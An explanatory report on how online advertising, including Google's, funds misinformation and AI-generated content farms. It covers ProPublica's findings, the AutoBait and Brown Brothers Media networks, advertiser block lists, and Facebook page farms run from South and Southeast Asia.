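Two of ProPublica's other lists come closer to testing whether Google enforced its rules. The International Fact-Checking Network, which links about 100 fact-checking organizations, supplied 814 articles with false claims about covid-19, and 42% of them carried Google advertisements. Science Feedback, a French nonprofit, supplied 427 climate articles that its reviewers had rated false, and 20% of them carried Google advertisements. Nearly all of the articles on both lists should have been ineligible. The lists are good evidence that Google missed a lot, but because the articles came from many countries and languages,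 they show little about where it missed most.

Google's spokesperson, Michael Aciman, told ProPublica that the company enforced its policies in more than 50 languages and had put more money into languages other than English. He said it had removed advertisements from 1.7 billion pages and 63,000 sites in 2021, but would not say how many people worked on languages other than English. After ProPublica contacted it, Google removed its advertisements from at least 14 of the sites, including a Bosnian outlet that the US government had sanctioned months earlier.

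Google's ads on the sanctioned outlet are hard to explain as a judgment call, since checking a sanctions list requires no knowledge of Bosnian politics. Google also had access to much of the information ProPublica used. It displayed fact-checkers' verdicts in its search results but did not use them to decide where ads could run.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

According to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*, Google took action against more than 480 million pages and 245,000 publisher sites, less than a third of the pages but almost four times the sites it reported for 2021. The drop in pages could mean that publishers broke fewer rules, that Google checked less or that it counted differently, so the totals are weak evidence of whether enforcement improved.

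Sexual content accounts for 409 million of the pages in the breakdown, about 85%. The other categories are mostly weapons, gambling, alcohol and similar topics, and none covers unreliable claims. The listed categories already add up to about 481 million pages, so unless Google counted many pages twice, it acted against very few for false claims about health, elections or the climate. In its report for 2021, by contrast, Google highlighted more than half a million pages with false claims about covid-19 and elections.

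Google published separate snapshots for 14 markets, including Brazil, Turkey, South Africa and the European Union, but not for Serbia, Bosnia, Nigeria, Kenya or Senegal. The main report has no figures by language, which readers would need to check Aciman's claim.

The European Union has a voluntary code on disinformation, and companies that sign it choose which measures to accept. Since July 2025, according to the European Commission, the code has been part of the framework of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and independent auditors check each year whether signatories keep to it. One of its commitments is to stop funding disinformation. Google (2025) and Google (2026), the company's reports on the two halves of 2025, show that its advertising business had signed three of the measures under that commitment. These cover telling advertisers where their advertisements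 run, giving auditors access, and offering advertisers tools to avoid unwanted sites. All three leave it largely to advertisers to avoid false-news sites.

According to both reports, Google had introduced nothing new under this commitment and did not plan to introduce anything within six months. Google warns that it can't always announce changes in advance, so the reports may omit some planned changes.

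The reports contain figures for each country. For Croatia, the only EU member among the three Balkan countries on ProPublica's list, Google reports taking 149,653 actions for misrepresentation in the second half of 2025 against advertisements that companies had submitted. The reports don't show how many Croatian news pages lost their advertising revenue.

At other times Google has acted quickly against a whole class of publishers. It stopped paying Russian state-funded media in February 2022, as the invasion of Ukraine began, and the following month it stopped payments for content that condoned the war. In August 2024 it suspended payments to all publishers based in Russia. Google could apply the first and last of these rules without reading the articles, but deciding whether a story in Serbian is false requires a person or program that can read it and check the facts.

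Local fact-checkers already do this work, but it became harder in 2025. After Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States, Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, called fact-checkers "the worst censors," and pro-government tabloids repeated the attack. SEE Check's *State of disinformation in the SEE region* describes similar hostility elsewhere in the region, though the network's members kept working throughout the year.

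### How little the sites matter to advertising companies

Google would probably lose little money by dropping the worst sites in the United States. The Carter Center and the McCain Institute at Arizona State University studied the question with data from 2021 and 2022. They could not see what any site earned, so they used two kinds of public file. A publisher's ads.txt file names the companies that may sell its advertising space, and a seller's sellers.json file names the publishers it works for. When the two matched, the researchers treated the site as ready to sell advertising space.

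The study defined a disinformation site as one that NewsGuard had found to publish false content repeatedly. Of 1,098 such sites with usable traffic estimates, only 348 had an ads.txt file, but those 348 received 81% of the visits. Automated advertising was much more common on popular sites than on small ones. The 81% is the share of visits that went to sites set up for automated advertising, not the share on which an advertisement appeared.

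Disinformation sites received 1.03% of all visits to the sites NewsGuard rates. Across 328 advertising companies, an average of 2.9% of the visits to each company's clients went to disinformation sites. This average is higher because it gives every company equal weight, including a few small ones whose clients were mostly disinformation sites. Only 35% of the companies had any disinformation sites as clients. Disinformation sites also showed fewer advertisements, about 3.5 on a home page compared with 10.4 for trustworthy sites, so their share of all advertisements sold was probably well under 1%.

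Some of the companies had promised to avoid disinformation publishers altogether. OpenX and Revcontent both have policies against misinformation, but the researchers found 20 such publishers among OpenX's direct clients and 29 among Revcontent's.

The researchers could not examine Google in the same way, even though it appeared in these sites' files more often than any other company. Google had hidden the publisher's identity in 72.9% of its seller records, against an average of 0.5% at the other companies. Google hides publishers unless they ask to be shown, while most of the industry does the reverse. ProPublica has estimated that this lets about a million publishers stay anonymous to the advertisers on their pages.

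The study suggests that protecting revenue is a poor reason to keep these sites as clients in the United States. It may be a better reason in the Balkans, where the outlets that fact-checkers catch most often include some of the biggest publishers in their countries. Dropping them could mean losing a good part of the local market. *Defunding Disinformation in the Balkans* (2023), a report by the Serbian pro-democracy group CRTA, found that major global brands spent hundreds of millions of euros with outlets that spread disinformation in Serbia and Bulgaria. That sum isn't limited to Google's advertisements, but it is too large for obscure websites to have earned.

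### Companies that pay without knowing it

The advertisers seem mostly unaware of where their money goes. Google placed an American Red Cross advertisement on a far-right German site, beside an article that compared covid-19 to the flu. The Red Cross told ProPublica that it did not directly control the placement.

*Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash* (Ahmad, Sen and colleagues, 2024) measures how common it is for companies' ads to appear on misinformation websites. The study combines lists of these websites with records from a service that visits about 10,000 websites a day and notes which companies are advertising on them. The data for 2019 to 2021 cover 42,595 advertisers and 5,485 websites, 1,276 of which the study classes as misinformation sites. Three-quarters of the misinformation sites carried advertising, and few had a paywall. Depending on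 the industry, between 46% and 82% of companies had ads on at least one misinformation site.

Among the 100 most active advertisers of each year, 79.8% of those that bought through automated platforms appeared on a misinformation site in an average week, compared with 7.74% of those that did not. Much of this tenfold gap probably exists because a company's ads may appear on thousands of sites in a week if it buys through a platform, but on only a few if it deals directly with publishers.

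The researchers also surveyed 442 managers and executives, recruited through the alumni networks of two universities' executive programs. Only 20% thought their company's advertisements had recently appeared on misinformation sites. Many asked the researchers to check their companies, and of those the researchers could find in their data, about 81% had advertisements on such sites. People who ask for a check may not be typical, but self-selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

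### What customers do when they find out

Ahmad and colleagues then ran an experiment on 4,039 American internet users. Each participant ranked six companies that sell fast food, food delivery or taxi rides, and had a one-in-five chance of winning a $25 gift card from their top choice. The participants did not know they would get to choose again. Before the second choice, the researchers gave randomly selected groups different pieces of true information.

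In the control group, which read something unrelated to advertising, 4% changed their minds. The figure was 13 percentage points higher among people who learned that their favorite company's advertisements had appeared on misinformation sites. The effect was still 10 points among people who were also told that automated platforms place many of these advertisements, and 8 points among people who saw a ranking that showed all six companies on such sites, some more often than others.

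By their own ratings, people who switched gave up about 39% of the card's value, or $9.85. Women and people who had voted for Joe Biden reacted more strongly, and the company's regular customers reacted less strongly.

The 13-point effect is probably an upper limit on what a news report would do to sales, because participants made one small purchase decision right after reading about misinformation. Even then, most kept their first choice. All the participants were American, so the experiment doesn't show how customers in Belgrade or Istanbul would respond.

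Smaller languages present a further obstacle, because customers and managers can react only to placements that somebody has noticed. Google has let advertisers upload lists of sites to avoid since 2021, and Ahmad and colleagues recommend using lists from NewsGuard or the Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that rates websites. In 2022, NewsGuard concentrated on the most visited sites in the United States, Canada and four large European countries, so its list would have protected a brand much better in English than in Bosnian or Turkish. Serbian readers are the people most likely to notice an advertisement for Coach handbags beside a false Serbian article about vaccines, but they may never have bought one of the handbags.

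### Why small markets get less checking

A former Google manager who had worked on trust and safety told Silverman, Talbot and colleagues that Google decides how much to spend on oversight by weighing bad publicity first, then the risk of regulation, then revenue (*How Google's Ad Business Funds Disinformation Around the World*, 2022). English-speaking markets matter most on all three counts, the manager said, so most of the effort goes there.

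Suppose it costs 50 cents to have a person check one article. When a buyer uses Google Ads, Google keeps about 32% of the payment. At AsterioBid's average rates, that is roughly 33 cents per thousand ad showings in the United States, 8 cents in India and 4 cents in Indonesia. One check therefore uses up Google's income from about 1,500 showings in the United States, 6,500 in India or 12,000 in Indonesia. Reviewers in poorer countries earn less, which narrows the gap. But translating the rules, training reviewers and following local politics costs about as much for a language with a few million readers as for one with hundreds of millions.

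This is an inference from prices, and the evidence for it is thin. The manager spoke anonymously, and Google has not confirmed the account. ProPublica's figures agree with it for Turkey and the Balkans, but less well for Brazil, a very large market where 24 of 30 sites carried Google advertisements, and for the smaller Latin American countries, where the share was less than half as high. The German-language result points toward regulation or publicity, but Google also earns well in Germany, so the result can't separate either from income. The evidence does support the claim that Google checks more carefully where a failure would do it more harm. Low advertising rates are one reason a failure in Serbia does it little harm, though probably not the main one.

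Language models give Google many more pages to check in every language, including the thousands of AI content farms that NewsGuard has counted, but they also make checking cheaper, since a model can read Serbian without a Serbian reviewer. Google says that AI helped detect more than 97% of the pages it acted on in 2025. If the cost of reviewers was what held back enforcement in small languages, the gap with English should now be shrinking. Repeating ProPublica's scan would show whether it is, especially with a sample of reliable sites in each language for comparison.

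## Two networks of generated websites: AutoBait and Brown Brothers Media

ProPublica had to work out from the outside which false-news sites Google was paying. In early 2026, the operators of another group of websites accidentally revealed their method by leaving the instructions for their AI models in their pages' JavaScript, where anyone could read them.

Researchers at DoubleVerify, a company that checks where its clients' advertisements appear, found the code. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, describe more than 200 made-for-advertising sites that each looked like an independent lifestyle blog. They called the network AutoBait but did not name its operators.

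### AutoBait's templates

The operators' main template had three blanks, for a title, the length of the summary and the number of slides. A language model then wrote a slideshow to fit the title. Every slide needed a headline of four to seven words and a paragraph of 50 to 70 words in conversational American English, and the most shocking slides had to come first. Most of the sample headlines were symptoms, such as "A mole with a funny shape."

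The operators used a second prompt for the pictures, which they wanted to look like snapshots from an ordinary phone. For a rash or a lump, they asked for a close-up in which it filled at least 60% of the frame. If the story needed a person, the default was a tired or shocked woman over 30 with messy hair and no makeup, not looking at the camera.

Two more templates made trivia and personality quizzes with 100 questions each. The trivia template requires a correct answer to every question but also exactly three correct answers in the whole quiz, so presumably nobody was checking the quizzes. The same template specifies an adult American audience. Wherever the operators live, they wanted readers from the market where advertisers pay the most.

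### What one slideshow costs and earns

The operators paid an image generator 4 cents a slide, so the images for their longest articles, which had 56 slides, cost $2.24. This is evidently the source of DoubleVerify's "less than $2.25", which seems to leave out the text because it cost so little. With images, these articles cost about 45 times as much as the 5-cent article in the earlier examples, but each extra slide also added space for advertisements.

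Each slide could hold up to eight banners, so a visitor who clicked through all 56 slides could see up to 448 advertisements. At an assumed CPM of 50 cents, 448 advertisements would earn about 22 cents, and ten such visitors would cover the cost of the article. The table repeats the calculation at AsterioBid's average rates, before any exchange takes its share. The last column assumes that the operator paid 3 cents for the visitor, the price in Chris Kane's example.

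| CPM | Earned from one full read | Full reads to repay $2.24 | Slides to repay a 3-cent click |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.04 (United States) | 47 cents | 5 | 4 |
| $0.50 (assumed) | 22 cents | 10 | 8 |
| $0.24 (India) | 11 cents | 21 | 16 |
| $0.13 (Indonesia) | 6 cents | 39 | 29 |

An Indonesian who reads to the end brings in about 6 cents, while an American who opens an ordinary page with five advertisements brings in about half a cent. An operator can make up for low advertising rates by showing enough banners, provided the reader keeps clicking.

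Most readers surely don't click 56 times. But each slide costs 4 cents and earns 0.4 cents a view at the assumed rate, so it pays for itself once ten people have seen it, however long the article is. Later slides are riskier because fewer people reach them, which may be why the operators wanted the most sensational material in the first five to ten slides.

The banners also reloaded every few seconds, and the table does not count these reloads. A 60-word paragraph takes about 15 seconds to read. If the banners changed every five seconds, one slide would show 24 advertisements instead of eight, and the article would recover its cost after four full reads instead of ten.

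The assumed 50 cents per thousand impressions is probably cautious for 2023 and may be about right for a site that careful buyers now avoid. The ANA's 2023 audit implies a price of roughly $2.50 per thousand on made-for-advertising sites, but that includes the fees of everyone between advertiser and site, and it dates from before agencies began to block such sites.

AutoBait looks less profitable as a whole than a single page does. Nagornov and colleagues credit it with tens of millions of impressions. At 50 cents per thousand, 10 to 90 million impressions would bring in $5,000 to $45,000. They also estimate that a network like this can publish tens of thousands of pages a month. The pictures for ten thousand articles of the longest kind would cost $22,400, and it would take about 45 million impressions to pay for them. So either most articles were much shorter, or DoubleVerify saw only part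 of the advertising, or AutoBait made little money.

### Where AutoBait's readers came from

Nagornov and colleagues do not explain how people reached the sites. Some visitors came because the domains had been used before. Many had belonged to real publications whose owners let the registration lapse, Gilit Saporta of DoubleVerify told Axios in *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026). One had belonged to a financial blogger who died. The new owner of such a domain gets its old links and some of its visitors.

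The operators probably bought the rest. A slideshow about moles has few regular readers, and the prompts are written for strangers who have clicked on a title or who might stop "mid-scroll" at a shocking picture, which is how people come across advertisements in a social media feed.

DoubleVerify directly documented operators buying visits in another scheme, which it calls DreamScheme. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* describes advertisements that show AI-generated women and promise a virtual girlfriend. People who click are sent to paid search results and generated pages full of advertising. The scheme's networks drew over two million visits a month in early 2026, and DoubleVerify estimates that one of them could earn in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The operators can replace the advertisements within hours, so people who learn to ignore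 one version may fall for the next.

DreamScheme depends on generated content both in the advertisements that bring visitors and on the pages that earn the money back. If a cheaper advertisement gets more people to click, each visitor costs less, and buying visitors was the largest remaining cost in the trade.

### Brown Brothers Media and its old titles

Brown Brothers Media got readers from Google without paying for each click. Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, three brothers from Australia, founded the company in the early 2020s and based it in Vietnam, where living and labor were relatively cheap, according to AV Club's *Read This*. It started with the brothers' own websites, including Hack Spirit and Global English Editing. Its gig writers, many of whom lived in Vietnam, the Philippines and other parts of Southeast Asia, produced cheap articles.

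Then generative AI became good enough to do the writing. Former insiders told the technology site Futurism that the company fired a large proportion of its writers in 2024 (Dupré and Christian, 2026, *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*). A few months later, in September, Justin Brown warned in a YouTube video that writers should be "scared right now" about AI.

Dupré (2026), in *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media*, found that the company bought more websites as it automated more of the work. Many were struggling publications with an established subject and readership, such as Space Daily, Silicon Canals and VegOut. The company kept their names and published many thousands of generated articles a month across the network. Maggie Ortlieb, who founded VegOut and ran it for about ten years before selling it, has said it became "just another AI-written content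 website."

Space Daily had covered spaceflight for more than three decades. Under Brown Brothers Media it published articles under the names "Dr. Katherine Chen," supposedly a former engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and "Dr. James Whitfield," supposedly a researcher at the European Space Agency. *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that neither person exists. The European Space Agency had no record that Whitfield ever worked there.

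The company admitted that its publications had used bylines of invented people, some with false credentials, and called this wrong. It said it had stopped in May 2026 and begun correcting or removing the old articles. But Tangermann found that the mass deletions, including those of Chen and Whitfield, came after Futurism started investigating.

In a 2025 press release about an acquisition, Brown Brothers Media said its sites had passed 50 million page views a month. Dupré and Christian warn that such figures are hard to check without a site's internal data. Futurism estimates that Space Daily alone gets ten million a month. If all 50 million views came from Americans and each page carried five advertisements at AsterioBid's average rate, the network would earn about $260,000 a month before the exchanges took their share. The same traffic from Indonesia would earn about $32,500.

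### What an old newsroom's name is worth

Google ranks pages partly by how many other sites link to them and how well those sites rank. A site that has published for 30 years has collected links from universities, newspapers and hobbyists, and all of them still point to the same address after a sale. A new site has none, however good its articles are. A company that buys the old site also gets its ranking, and can use it to promote far more articles than the old newsroom could have written.

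Brown Brothers Media seems to have got most of its visitors this way. Dupré and Christian (2026), in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, found that the company's titles often appeared at the very top of the "For You" page in Google News, sometimes with several slight variations of one story. Those variations took up space that other publishers' stories might have filled.

The cost of buying the same traffic gives a rough estimate of the ranking's value. At Kane's 3 cents a click, ten million visits a month would cost $300,000. If each visitor opened two pages, Space Daily's traffic would cost about $150,000 a month. The site's reputation doesn't account for all of that, since the number of articles also helped, but a new site with the same articles would probably have had to buy much of the traffic.

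A struggling newsroom that sells its name can't earn anything like that from it. Suppose the newsroom spends $15,000 a month on 100 reported articles and earns $15,000 from advertising. The business is worth almost nothing to its owner, but a buyer who replaces the reporters with a model keeps nearly all of the $15,000, even if readership never grows. Names sell for less where honest reporting earns less, and it earns least in emerging markets. However, all the named titles in this case published in English, and a local-language title would bring its buyer low local advertising rates along with its ranking.

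The value also depends on Google's continued trust. Google gave Futurism only a general comment before the investigation came out and seemed to take no lasting action. By September 30, 2026, about two weeks after the investigation was published, Brown Brothers Media had stopped publishing, at least temporarily. Madata.GR's *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (2026) reported in early October that the company's sites had disappeared from Google News and no longer came up even in searches for their exact names. Google had also cut off some of the sites on ProPublica's lists only after reporters asked about them. The work of Space Daily's earlier writers presumably became hard to find too, because it is at the same address.

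### Counting the sites

AutoBait and Brown Brothers Media are two cases among many, and the published counts differ enormously. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, reports that NewsGuard had identified 3,749 AI content farms in 16 languages by June 23, 2026. The languages include Indonesian, Thai, Tagalog and Turkish but not Vietnamese, Hindi, Urdu or Serbian, which may only mean that NewsGuard has not searched in those languages.

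In March the total was 3,006, and NewsGuard said it was finding 300 to 500 new sites a month. The June total implies only about 220 a month. One possible reason is that the tracker's stricter definition also requires strong evidence of little human oversight of the content.

DeepSee, a firm that gathers data on websites for advertisers, lists 221,194 AI slop domains ("slop" being the usual insult for low-quality generated content), up from 96,791 in May 2025. Its list is 59 times as long as NewsGuard's. DeepSee includes every kind of site, while NewsGuard counts only those that present themselves as sources of news or information, and its analysts confirm each one. Both counts are rising, but neither is close to complete.

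Pages that DoubleVerify classes as AI slop made 184 million ad requests in January 2026 and 834 million in September, according to *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). In the second quarter, there were more than five times as many such sites as a year earlier, and their traffic had quadrupled. Flynn and Fischer link this growth partly to brands and publishers that want to influence what chatbots recommend, so some of the new sites may not depend on advertising.

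An ad request only offers space for sale, and many requests find no buyer. Even if advertisers had bought the space in all 834 million of September's requests at $1.04 per thousand, the pages would have earned about $870,000 in total. *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DoubleVerify's revenue that quarter was $205.6 million. That revenue comes from many kinds of measurement, not only filtering slop, but the comparison gives an idea of how small the slop business looks in DoubleVerify's figures.

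Those figures are probably too low. If Brown Brothers Media had 50 million page views a month, four advertisements on each page would have produced 200 million requests, more than DoubleVerify counted across all AI slop in January. Either the company exaggerated its traffic or DoubleVerify's count leaves out networks like it. Former news sites with real histories would be the hardest for a slop detector to classify.

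DoubleVerify, like NewsGuard, profits when advertisers worry about generated websites, and its article on AutoBait ends with an advertisement for its product AI SlopStopper. Shareholders have also sued DoubleVerify over what it told investors, including about how well it detects bots, according to PPC Land, although the lawsuits don't concern AutoBait. This is a reason to be somewhat skeptical of the growth figures, but much less so of the AutoBait prompts, because the researchers published the code.

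### Who pays for the advertisements

Well-known companies have been paying for generated sites from early on. *Funding the Next Generation of Content Farms* (Brewster, Fishman and Xu, 2023) reports that NewsGuard analysts checked 217 such sites in May and June 2023 and saw 393 advertisements from 141 major brands on 55 of them. Google had supplied most of these advertisements, according to Marketing Brew's *Ads for blue-chip brands are being served on ‘unreliable’ AI-generated sites* (2023), even though its rules forbid its advertisements on what Euronews (2023) quotes as "spammy automatically-generated content." The rule depends on whether a page offers anything original or useful, so a generated article can comply, and someone has to judge which ones do.

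In October 2025, a site called News 24 claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of halftime performer. Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. Advertisements for Expedia, AT&T and several other brands appeared beside the story.

Generated sites are one of the smaller sources of waste for large advertisers that audit their spending. Made-for-advertising sites take about 1% of the money in the ANA benchmark. In the second quarter of 2026, intermediaries' fees took 27.2%, and advertisements that nobody could see took another 10.1% (ANA, 2026). DoubleVerify's figures fit this pattern, since 834 million requests are few compared with the 35.5 billion impressions, bought by 21 advertisers, that a single audit covered.

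### How block lists and detectors work

Before a buying platform bids on an ad slot, it can check the site's address against a list and decline to bid if the address is there. Advertisers call this pre-bid filtering. The auction leaves no time to examine the page, so the platform normally relies on a list compiled beforehand. NewsGuard's list is available for pre-bid filtering through The Trade Desk, a large buying platform, and advertisers can also license it directly.

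To find such sites, NewsGuard uses software from Pangram Labs that detects AI-written text. Such detectors generally learn from many human and generated texts, then estimate which kind a new text resembles. They do better with a whole site than with a single short article because the same habits of phrasing recur. For AutoBait, the shared code was better evidence than the prose. Each site looked independent, and only a comparison across sites exposed the network.

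A list is always somewhat out of date, and generated sites cost so little that an operator can run hundreds and replace those that end up on one. Other operators pose as publishers that buyers already trust. DoubleVerify's *The Rise of AI-Generated Slop Sites* (2025) describes an earlier network of over 200 properties, many of which imitated legitimate publications, with addresses such as cbsnewz.com. PPC Land adds that DoubleVerify has documented more than 100 cases of people manipulating ads.txt files to divert money from legitimate publishers.

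Rocky Moss, who runs DeepSee, suggests a stricter approach for ad space sold through Google's exchange, in which advertisers buy only from a list of sites that have appeared consistently in the auctions for more than a year. That would stop most newly registered domains, but it would also exclude an honest new newsroom for its first year, while Space Daily would pass easily.

### Honest publishers on the wrong list

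A block list becomes harder to check by hand as it grows. DeepSee's full list, which also covers made-for-advertising sites without generated text, grew by about 135,000 domains in roughly a year, or more than 300 a day. Nobody has published an error rate for it. If 1% of its entries were mistakes, about 2,400 sites would be wrongly listed.

Small publishers in poorer countries are probably at greater risk of such mistakes. Detectors have less training text in low-resource languages. A newsroom with two reporters also has good reasons to use a model to translate agency stories or tidy up its English, and a detector may then classify much of the site as generated. Under NewsGuard's rules, the newsroom can protect itself by clearly disclosing its use of AI, if it knows about the rule.

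An advertiser loses little if its list wrongly excludes an Indonesian news site, because it can reach similar readers elsewhere at $0.13 per thousand. If the list wrongly lets a content farm through, the advertiser may be named in a report like NewsGuard's. Companies that sell lists answer to advertisers, so they have reason to block a site when in doubt.

A publisher may never find out that platforms have stopped bidding on its advertising space, because they don't have to explain why. At Indonesian rates, a site with 500,000 monthly views and five advertisements a page already earns only about $325 a month. As bidders drop out, prices fall toward the minimum the publisher has set, which looks the same to the newsroom as a weak month for advertising.

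Advertisers have meanwhile moved their money to private marketplaces, where small sites rarely appear. According to the law firm Reed Smith, 59% of spending in the ANA's 2023 study went to open marketplaces, where anyone can buy, and these carried more made-for-advertising impressions than private ones. By the second quarter of 2025, nearly 88% of spending went through private marketplaces, according to ANA (2025). The two samples aren't identical, but the change is too large to be explained by sampling alone. In a private marketplace the seller invites selected buyers, which usually takes a sales team and enough readers to interest a large brand. A two-person newsroom has neither, so it sells in open auctions alongside content farms, where careful advertisers now spend little.

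## Operators in Vietnam, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and India who publish for richer countries

DoubleVerify did not say who ran AutoBait or where they lived. Researchers have found it easier to locate operators who find their readers on Facebook, because Facebook discloses the location of some pages' administrators. Many of these operators live in South and Southeast Asia and publish for readers in North America, Europe and Australia. They practice audience arbitrage as the young people of Veles did, but they use an AI model for most of the writing.

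### 340 pages run largely from Vietnam

*Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel et al., 2026) began with an investigation in Canada and traced a network of 340 Facebook pages, run largely from Vietnam, that also targeted the United States, Britain and other parts of Europe. Since 2025 the pages have published 355,296 posts, mostly about politics, celebrities and sports, which have drawn more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares. On the busiest day, May 4, 2026, they published 3,919 posts, or about 12 per page.

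The operators created and renamed pages in batches, published the same invented stories across the network, and reused one template for several public figures, including politicians from opposing parties. The renaming is the best evidence that the pages have common management, because strangers who learned the trade from the same videos might copy each other's stories but probably wouldn't rename their pages at the same time. The shared template suggests that the motive was not partisan, since anyone working for a party would be unlikely to tell the same story about both sides.

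A false post typically takes a real subject in the news and adds an invented quote, statistic or scene. It leads readers to a website of fabricated news that sells advertising through Google's systems or another automated exchange, so part of what a company or public body pays to reach Canadians goes to someone in Vietnam. Lavigne and colleagues found Canadian companies and public bodies among the advertisers and describe them as funding the network inadvertently.

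The researchers also checked 5,894 posts from the pages about Canadian news and found that 54% were false or unsupported. Some of the unsupported claims may be true, so the provably false share is smaller. The checked posts are less than 2% of the network's output, and the 54% figure may not hold for its celebrity and sports pages. The other 46% probably help the business too, because a page that sometimes reports real events is easier to mistake for a news outlet.

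Canada is an unusual market for fake news pages because Meta has blocked real news on Facebook and Instagram there since 2023. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, the research group where Lavigne works, estimates that the block reduced Canadians' views of journalism by 11 million a day and that three-quarters of Canadians never noticed it. Clickbait pushed newsrooms out of the top ten in Myanmar, but in Canada Meta had already removed them, and pages that merely looked like news could still post.

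Lavigne and colleagues' summary gives no revenue figure, but engagement allows a rough guess. The average post drew about 267 reactions, comments and shares. If each of these meant one visit to the website, every visitor was American and each page carried five advertisements at AsterioBid's average rate, a post would earn $1.39 before the exchanges took their share. With Indonesian visitors, it would earn 17 cents. The assumed number of visits could be several times too high or too low. Still, it would be hard to pay anyone that little to write an original story in a foreign language, while a model can do it for a few cents.

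### BeeUp and its 25 employees

The best view inside such a business comes from BeeUp, a company in Hanoi. Källkritikbyrån, a Swedish fact-checking site, came across it after a photograph of an exhausted nurse named Inês, posted with a story about two dying patients, drew more than 65,000 interactions on Facebook. AI had generated both the photograph and the story. *Bí ẩn 'Hupchao'* (Phương Linh, 2026), which retells the investigation for Vietnamese readers, reports that the page that posted the photograph had an American phone number but an email address at a Vietnamese domain, embers.vn. A Facebook search for that domain turned up many more pages with Swedish names, most of which had appeared at about the same time. The article's headline credits BeeUp with 1,700 pages and 10 million followers.

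In November 2026, BeeUp's chief executive, Ngo Dang Hung, spoke to journalists about the business for the first time. According to *Vietnamese nepnieuwsfabrieken verklaren 70 BN'ers onterecht dood op Facebook*, an investigation by Vermanen, Druijf and colleagues for the Dutch public broadcaster KRO-NCRV, about 25 people work for BeeUp in Hanoi, each making posts for three or four countries. Ngo said they mostly choose European countries because these are fairly easy to exploit and others bring in too little money. He also admitted that his staff publish fake news, and said that nobody checks the posts.

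The investigation found 756 Dutch-language pages run from Vietnam, at least half of them by BeeUp. The pages had published at least 931,000 posts in two years. If BeeUp made half of those posts, it published about 640 a day in Dutch alone. Even if all 25 employees had worked only on Dutch pages, seven days a week, each would have had to produce about 25 posts a day, and they also covered other countries. This is only possible if a model does the writing and translating.

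Those posts drew 27.3 million reactions and 8.9 million comments, or about 39 per post. The Canadian study found 267 per post, but its figure includes shares. The pages had 8.7 million followers, but a sample suggested that a large share of them were fake, so follower counts are a poor guide to how many people these networks reach. The Canadian and Dutch networks may also overlap, so adding their totals could count some activity twice.

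At their worst, the pages falsely reported the deaths of at least 70 well-known Dutch people, including King Willem-Alexander, and about 20 well-known Flemish people. Vũ Anh (2026), in *Báo Thụy Điển phanh phui điều tra chấn động*, reports a Swedish newspaper's finding that a Vietnamese "fake news farm" had used the disappearance of an 18-year-old to attract millions of views.

Fact-checkers have found similar pages aimed at Poland, Hungary, Australia and other countries, according to Lead Stories' *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026). Lead Stories, an American fact-checking site that helped with the Dutch investigation, has counted at least 300 pages aimed at Americans, with stories about more than 500 celebrities. It was already describing such networks in 2021, before chatbots could write the posts.

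Cambodia also appears to be a base for this kind of publishing. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026) describes at least 500 Facebook pages and 39 websites that pose as American news outlets, attract readers with hostile stories about Muslims and immigrants, and earn money through Google AdSense. The evidence for a Cambodian origin is good but partial. Facebook disclosed administrators' locations for 119 of the pages, and 56 of those had at least one administrator in Cambodia. Registration records gave a location for only eight of the 39 websites, all in Siem Reap province. Every domain with a known registration date was less than a year old.

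### A Pakistani creator and his British viewers

Some operators don't need a website, because Meta pays them directly for what they post. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) is about a man in Pakistan who ran a Facebook page called Britain Today, with 192,000 followers. The Bureau, a British nonprofit newsroom, did not name him for his safety. One of his videos, which had around 400,000 views on Facebook and Instagram, showed an AI-generated Keir Starmer, Britain's prime minister, in Islamic dress, praising "crazy violent Muslim immigrants". The man also runs accounts that share verses from the Quran, and he uses a title reserved for people who have memorized the whole book.

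He told the Bureau that he earned about $1,500 a month from that one page. He said AI came up with the page's name and the content of its videos, and he mentioned Grok and Google's image generator Whisk. He also copied footage of British protests from Twitter and TikTok. He had learned from YouTube tutorials and from other creators, whom he paid to teach him. In one tutorial he sent to the reporters, a creator asks Google's Gemini for trending news and pastes its summary into CapCut, a video editor that generates a video from the text. ChatGPT then makes the thumbnail, and the creator doesn't need to understand the video at any step.

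When a British Muslim reporter confronted the operator, he said that his English was poor and that he hadn't looked at what the videos said. "We have no interest in news," he told the Bureau in Urdu. He thanked the reporter and promised to delete the posts, but many stayed up on Instagram until Meta removed the account. The Bureau doubts that he could have missed all the visual clues. His ignorance may have been partly an excuse, but he didn't need to understand the videos, since he could see from the view counts which ones to make more of.

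A few days after the Bureau's article, the BBC also reported on a page called Britain Today. Daily FT's *BBC links Sri Lanka to AI anti-immigration content targeting UK* (2026) says that Meta's transparency tools placed the page in Sri Lanka. Two operators may have chosen the same obvious name, or people in both countries may have managed one page, so these attributions can be uncertain even with Meta's own data.

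### The academy in Sri Lanka

The Bureau had already worked with The Times and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, to investigate a larger business in Sri Lanka. ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025) identified 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups, with a combined audience of 1.6 million, and linked them to a man who ran an "online academy" that taught people to earn money from Facebook. Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation* names him as Geeth Sooriyapura, who calls himself a "Facebook ads king" and claims to have earned $300,000 from such pages.

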